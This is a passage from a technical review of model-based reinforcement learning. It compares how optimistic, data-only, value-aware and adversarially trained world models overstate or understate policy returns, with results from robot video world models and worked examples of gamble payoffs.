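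The clearest evidence for better exploration comes from Acrobot and Cartpole, the two simulated control tasks with rare rewards. The mean and median scores rose on both tasks, including when the agent had to learn from images. The Acrobot scores are still very low compared with a perfect score of 1,000. On most of the other control tasks, the two versions performed about the same.

The results with STORM are weaker. The mean rose from 75.9% to 80.7%, but only because of Krull, and the average over the other 25 games fell slightly. On Freeway, where STORM scored zero, the optimistic version averaged 6.4 over five seeds, but its median was still zero.

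Nobody seems to have published an independent replication yet. The published results are all scores from the real environment. They show that a small bias toward reward does not ruin a model and can help on some tasks, but they do not show how much the bias inflates the policy's return under the model.

### Optimism in the reward instead of the model

SOMBRL gets its optimism without biasing the dynamics model. The agent fits the model to data alone and estimates how uncertain each prediction is, usually from the disagreement within an ensemble of networks. It then trains its policy in the average model with the reward

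r(s, a) + λ · σ(s, a)

where σ is the size of the uncertainty and λ is a weight. Sukhija and colleagues prove that, for a suitable λ and under assumptions about how smooth the dynamics are, this score is at least the real return of every policy with high probability. It is therefore an upper bound, the reverse of MnM's lower bound. They also prove that the average regret per episode goes to zero for many kinds of smooth dynamics.

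As in reward-biased likelihood, the score deliberately overstates the return, but here the overstatement comes from a separate bonus term. An engineer can remove the bonus to get the model's ordinary estimate of the return, or use the same model to estimate the chance of an accident, and neither estimate is deliberately biased toward good outcomes. The policy can still exploit accidental errors in the model, and it still seeks out unfamiliar actions, so dangerous trials remain a problem.

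The experiments suggest that an agent can get much of the benefit of optimism without a biased model. MBPO with the bonus solved rare-reward versions of two simple control tasks that agents without it failed to solve. DreamerV3 with the bonus scored points in the Atari game Venture, where the ordinary version scored none. On two small tasks, the bonus also worked better than searching a confidence set for the most optimistic model, a method that took about three times as much computing time. Sukhija and colleagues attribute the difference to the difficulty of that search.

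They also trained a real remote-controlled car to drift into a parking position, rewarding it only near the goal. Without the bonus, the car learned the maneuver in one of five attempts. In the other four, the policy settled on not moving, so it never collected the data it needed to improve. With the bonus, the car learned to park within 20 trials.

Unlike SOMBRL, Optimistic World Models does not need an estimate of uncertainty. Mete and colleagues compare their agents only with the ordinary versions of DreamerV3 and STORM, so it is still unclear whether biasing the model improves exploration more than adding a bonus to the reward does.

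## Comparison cases: models trained only on data, or trained to lower the return

A dynamics model can overstate returns even if it isn't trained to favor high ones, so we need a baseline to measure how much that training adds. Robot world models trained only on recorded data show how large the gap between predicted and actual returns can be without it. Value-aware and adversarial models help separate the effect of using value in a model's training from the effect of favoring high values.

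### Overstatement from successful demonstrations

In 2026 several groups trained robot policies inside video world models, which take camera images and a sequence of robot actions and generate a video of what happens next. The policies are vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into actions. A separate network, the success classifier, labels each generated video by whether the robot completed the task. The video model isn't trained on reward, so if robots succeed too often in its videos, the cause must be something other than training the video model to raise the policy's return.

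Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, attribute a model's overestimates of success to its training data. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, so a model trained on them has few examples of a slipped grasp or a dropped object. To test this, they took 50 clips of a real robot interacting with an object, 30 successes and 20 failures, and replayed the recorded actions in a model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations. The model turned 11 of the 20 failures into successes and only 2 of the 30 successes into failures, so it predicted a success rate of 78% when the real rate was 60%.

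The actions in this test came from recordings, so no policy could search for actions that exploited the model. The 18-point overstatement came from the model alone.

Guo and colleagues then added real runs of the policy, including its failures, to the training data. The new model predicted success for only 1 of the 20 runs that failed, but the number of successful runs it predicted would fail rose from 2 to 4. Its predicted success rate was 54%, slightly too low. The extra data probably explains some of the improvement, but more data of the same kind should have reduced both types of error.

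The correction matters because the policy learns by imitating runs that succeed in the model. In the replay test, 28% of the uncorrected model's predicted successes were false, compared with 4% of the corrected model's. Guo and colleagues used the corrected model to generate 500 runs per task in each of two rounds. Average success on five real tasks rose from 46.0% to 86.8%, while a policy that imitated only successful real runs reached 75.2%. Guo and colleagues don't report results for a policy trained in the uncorrected model, so the effect of its false successes on the policy's real performance is unknown.

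### When the policy moves away from the data

Including failures in the data doesn't prevent overstatement if the policy keeps changing. In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained their first model on 1,500 runs of the initial policy, many of which failed, in LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks. As the policy trained in this model, its success rate there kept rising while its success in the actual test environment lagged behind. They use the term "hallucinated success" for cases where the generated video shows the robot completing a task that the same actions would fail to complete.

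Their remedy is to pause policy training, collect 1,000 runs of the improved policy and update the model with them. Afterward, the two success rates moved closer together. An ablation on two groups of tasks separates the effect of fresh data from that of more data:

| Data for the world model | Average success of the trained policy |
|---|---|
| 1,500 runs of the initial policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 runs of the initial policy | 77.5% |
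| 1,500 runs of the initial policy and 1,000 of the improved one | 82.5% |

With the same amount of data, including runs of the improved policy added 5 points. This supports the view that a policy trained in a fixed model drifts into situations that the model predicts badly. *OBSSPEC* (Montgomery, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a small model that predicts the output of a language agent's computer commands. By step 200 of the agent's training, a model frozen early on was 4.8 percentage points less accurate than an updated one, and the difference kept growing. The experiment measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the errors favored high reward.

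Jiang and colleagues also shorten the predictions by starting some simulated runs shortly before the point where the policy tends to fail, instead of at the beginning of the task. Fewer errors can then build up before that point. Without this change, average success falls from 82.5% to 79.7%. The one-step rollouts of MnM-approx also serve to limit the build-up of errors.

An imperfect model can still be very useful. Across four groups of tasks, the full method raised average success from 40.5% to 69.5%, while ordinary reinforcement learning with the same 2,500 real runs reached 44.6%.

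### Discounting rewards from unreliable predictions

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, keep the world model fixed and change the reward instead. They train a network to give each generated clip of eight frames an unreliability score H between 0 and 1. Its training targets come from comparing generated clips with real recordings of the same actions, using image features, depth and motion, along with a measure of image quality. During policy training, the reward R becomes

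(1 − αH) · R

where α sets the strength of the discount.

Like the log-ratio penalty, the discount discourages the policy from relying on predictions that don't match reality. But at α = 0.3, a success in a completely unreliable clip still earns 70% of the full reward, which is more than a correctly predicted failure, which earns zero. The discount also doesn't correct the opposite error, because a real success that the model wrongly shows as a failure earns zero with or without it.

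After 200 training steps at α = 0.3, the discount raised success on two groups of LIBERO tasks, from 69.2% to 77.2% and from 49.6% to 52.2%, but lowered it on a third, from 64.0% to 61.6%. Chen and colleagues found that the third group needed a stronger discount, and with α = 1 its success rate reached 66.2%. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for their version of WoVR and 27 for the initial policy. These differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence. Chen and colleagues do not report how far success in the model exceeded real success, so the experiment shows only that the discount can help the policy.

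### Measuring success inside and outside the model

In *GroundedDream*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the same policies from matched starting positions in learned models and in the LIBERO simulator, which served as the real environment. Two standard video models overestimated success, especially for weaker policies. This narrowed the differences between good and bad policies and made them harder to rank.

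The table combines their results with those of the replay test. The remedy in the replay test is to add real runs, while the other rows use a new training method, described below. Each bowl result comes from 25 starting positions, and "new positions" are outside the range in the model's training data.

| Test | Real success | Success in the original model | Success after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
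| Guo and colleagues, replayed clips | 60% | 78% | 54% |
| Liu and colleagues, first bowl task, usual positions | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| First bowl task, new positions | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| Second bowl task, usual positions | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| Second bowl task, new positions | 68% | 88% | 76% |
| One policy on a stove task | 42% | 58% | 50% |

The largest gap, 36 points, occurred when the bowl was moved to new positions. The policy's real success rate fell from 68% to zero, but its success rate in the model fell only from 60% to 36%. With the bowl in its usual positions, the same model understated the success rate by 8 points. Training only on data therefore doesn't always make a model optimistic, but it can make it very optimistic in unfamiliar situations.

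The success classifier accounts for part of the gap. On 500 simulator videos with known outcomes, it accepted 24 of 224 failures and rejected 8 of 276 successes. These errors raised the estimated success rate by only 3.2 points, but the classifier inflates the estimate more when a policy fails often. If the policy always failed, its estimated success rate would still be about 11%. The video model therefore probably accounts for most of the 36%.

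GroundedDream addresses this with a critic network that compares the model's videos with recordings that have the same starting image, instruction and actions. The model learns to generate videos that the critic can't distinguish from the recordings over several consecutive clips, while an ordinary video loss keeps the images sharp. The critic compares features from a pretrained video network, which reflect how a scene changes more than how it looks.

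This critic plays much the same role as the classifier in MnM-approx, but without a value term opposing it. GroundedDream therefore provides a rough version of the test missing from the MnM experiments. Policies trained in a model without the critic, but with the same data and the same training on its own predictions, succeeded in 74% and 76% of attempts on the two bowl tasks. With the critic, success rose to 88% and 100%. Each figure comes from one training run, but the gains over the original model held up in three runs on each task.

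Correcting the model also improved results on real robots. Success averaged over four tasks was 31% for the initial policy, 39% after training in the original, optimistic model and 51% after training in the corrected one, with 200 attempts for each policy.

One result complicates the explanation that policies learn to exploit fixed models. During policy training on one bowl task, the researchers replayed actions from the model in the simulator and checked whether the rewards matched the real outcomes. The original model's agreement score rose from 63% to 80% over 50 rounds (100% is perfect agreement), although the model never changed. If the policy had increasingly exploited the model, we would expect agreement to fall. The policy may have moved toward cleaner movements that the model predicted well. Whether training makes a fixed model less reliable seems to depend on which movements the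 policy learns as well as how long it trains.

### Matching value instead of raising it

In value-aware learning, the model's loss depends on the agent's value estimates but doesn't reward high ones. For a recorded state and action, the basic loss is

(E_q[V(ŝ′)] − E_p[V(s′)])²

where ŝ′ is the model's next state, s′ is the real one and V is the agent's value estimate. A stop-gradient on the second term prevents training from reducing the loss by changing the value of the real next state.

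The earlier gamble pays 10 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 5.5. A model that always predicts 10 and a model that always predicts 1 both have a loss of 4.5², or 20.25. Minimizing this loss lowers the first model's prediction and raises the second's until both reach 5.5. A joint objective still pushes the prediction toward high value when it is correct, and only the penalty or the data term opposes that push.

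A model with zero loss gives the same average next-state value as the real dynamics for the states, actions and value estimates used in its training. It adds no overstatement there, but it reproduces errors in the value estimate V, so if V is too high for the real next state, the model will match the inflated value. The policy can also learn to take actions that the data don't cover, where the model may be wrong.

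Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that the practical version of the loss has its own bias and can favor a wrong model when the model is probabilistic. An algorithm usually estimates the loss by drawing a next state from the model and comparing its value with the value of one real next state. This adds the variance of the model's predicted values to the loss, so training favors models with less variation than the real environment.

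This can raise or lower the predicted return, depending on which outcomes are common. Suppose the gamble pays 10 with probability 0.6 and 1 otherwise, and the model can predict only those two outcomes. The sampled loss is 81 when the prediction is wrong and zero when it is right. A model that predicts each outcome with its true probability is wrong 48% of the time, for an average loss of 38.9. A model that always predicts 10 is wrong only 40% of the time, for an average loss of 32.4, so training selects it even though it overstates the return by 3.6. If the probability of 10 is 0.4 instead, training selects a model that always predicts 1, which understates the return by the same amount.

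The same bias could remove a rare disaster from a model, as an optimistic objective does, but it would remove a rare large reward just as easily because nothing in the loss favors high reward. Voelcker and colleagues correct the bias by estimating the variance from at least two model samples and subtracting it. In the example, the corrected loss is lowest when the model gives the 10 its true probability of 0.6. A deterministic model avoids the bias because its predictions have no variance.

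The game-playing system MuZero uses a related loss to train the value estimates as well as the model, which causes a second bias. Suppose the model is perfect, and a good state worth 10 and a bad state worth 1 are equally likely. The model's random draw is independent of the real outcome, so when the model draws the good state, the loss compares that state's value with a target of 1 half the time. The loss is therefore lowest when both states are valued at 5.5. The average is right, but the agent can no longer tell the good state from the bad one. *λ-models* (2023) warns that in a random environment, neither the model nor the value function reaches the correct solution when they are trained together this way. Voelcker and colleagues recommend a standard value loss on real states instead.

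Joint training can therefore cause errors even when nothing in it favors high reward. These errors come from how the algorithm samples outcomes, and they can raise or lower the predicted return.

### Training the model against the policy

Adversarial model training reverses the push toward reward. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, use it for learning from a fixed dataset. The policy tries to maximize the model return while the model tries to minimize it:

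max over policies π of the min over models q of J(π, q)

The model's update relies on a formula for how its predictions affect the return:

∇J = E[(r + γV(s′) − Q(s, a)) · ∇ log q(s′, r | s, a)]

The average is over the states and actions the policy encounters in the model. The first factor is positive when an outcome is better than the agent expected from that action. Following this gradient upward would make good outcomes more likely, as the extra loss in Optimistic World Models does with a similar advantage term. RAMBO follows the gradient downward, which makes bad outcomes more likely.

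The reversed gradient needs a data term as much as the original does. Without one, the model could lower the return by predicting the worst possible outcome after every action, and the policy would have nothing to learn from. RAMBO's theory therefore considers only models that satisfy

E_D[TV(q_ML, q)²] ≤ ξ

where q_ML is the maximum-likelihood model, the average is over the dataset and ξ is a small constant. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. In practice, algorithms of this kind replace the strict limit with a weighted sum. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) describes it as an adversarial loss plus the negative log-likelihood of the recorded data.

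The theory shows that the real dynamics very likely satisfy the constraint. If they do, the lowest return in this set is a lower bound on the real return. This bound uses the ordinary model return, without the logarithm or the log-ratio. A model that reaches the minimum therefore doesn't overstate the policy's return, unlike the best model for MnM's bound.

RAMBO's bound, however, holds only if training finds the worst model in the set, or one close enough to it. MnM's exact bound holds for every model, and training only tightens it. RAMBO approximates the search for the worst model by alternating gradient steps on the policy and the model. If that search stops early, the policy's return in the model could still be higher than its real return.

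The price of this protection is excess caution, which is greatest where data are scarce. Suppose ξ is 0.0001, the maximum-likelihood model is exactly right about the gamble that pays 10 or 1 with equal probability, and the adversarial model changes only its predictions for this gamble. The constraint then limits the change according to the gamble's share of the dataset:

| Gamble's share of the data | Lowest allowed probability of the 10 | Model return of the gamble |
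|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.40 | 4.60 |
| 0.1% | 0.18 | 2.65 |
| 0.04% or less | 0 | 1.00 |

An agent that could instead take a guaranteed 4 would gamble only in the first case. In a dataset of 100,000 transitions, a 0.1% share is 100 observations, which is fairly convincing evidence that the gamble's average is above 4. The agent would still refuse it and lose 1.5 on average each time. Reducing ξ would make the agent less cautious, but also make the set less likely to contain the real dynamics.

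The same caution helps when the rare outcome is a disaster. The reward-biased model described earlier lowered the predicted chance of losing 1,000 from 1% to nearly zero, and the agent kept taking the action. An adversarial model would raise the predicted chance, so the agent would correctly do nothing.

Rigter and colleagues cite a theorem that limits how much return caution can lose. With high probability, the chosen policy is nearly as good as any policy whose states and actions the dataset covers well. The bound on the difference grows with 1/(1−γ)², a factor of 10,000 at γ = 0.99, and it is weak for policies that the data don't cover. The chosen policy can therefore miss a very good course of action that is rare in the data.

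The weight on the adversarial term is also hard to set. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* found that the agent's value estimates varied with the weight and diverged at some settings. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) groups several variants of the approach as "adversarial model-based pessimism". As its title suggests, it looks for a way to learn from fixed data without building in such caution.

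### What the comparisons can attribute

The robot studies show that a model can greatly overstate the return without a joint objective. Skewed data produced an overstatement of 18 points in VLAW's replay test, where no policy chose the actions. WoVR's gap grew as the policy changed, even though the data included many failures. MBPO's inflated early value estimates on the drawer task also came from a model fitted only to data. So if a jointly trained model overstates the return, its objective may explain all, some or none of the gap.

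The proofs and exact examples are better evidence that a joint objective adds its own bias toward overstating returns. With unlimited data and no optimization error, a maximum-likelihood model that can represent the real dynamics should not overstate returns, but the best model for MnM's bound still can. The adversarial gradient also supports this explanation, because training the model to lower the return instead of raising it reverses the direction of the distortion.

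Collecting more data could help tell these causes apart. Errors from skewed or outdated data should shrink as the dataset covers more failures and more of the current policy's behavior, as they did in VLAW and WoVR. Bias from training the model on the policy's objective would level off above zero if that objective's weight stayed fixed relative to the average data loss.

Existing experiments change how model training pushes the predicted return up or down, without measuring the effect on overstatement. MEX comes closest to testing an upward push because it adds a single value term to MBPO, but its tests and those of Optimistic World Models report only real returns. Rigter and colleagues report from an ablation that adversarial training is crucial to RAMBO's performance, but better performance doesn't show how accurate the model's predicted return was.

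Nobody seems to have published a study that trains models with positive, zero and negative weights on the reward term in the loss, keeps the algorithm and dataset the same, and compares each model's uncorrected return with the real return. The study would also need to evaluate the same fixed policies in all three models. If each model were used to train a different policy, the comparison would mix the effect of the reward term on the model with the effect of policies learning to exploit model errors.
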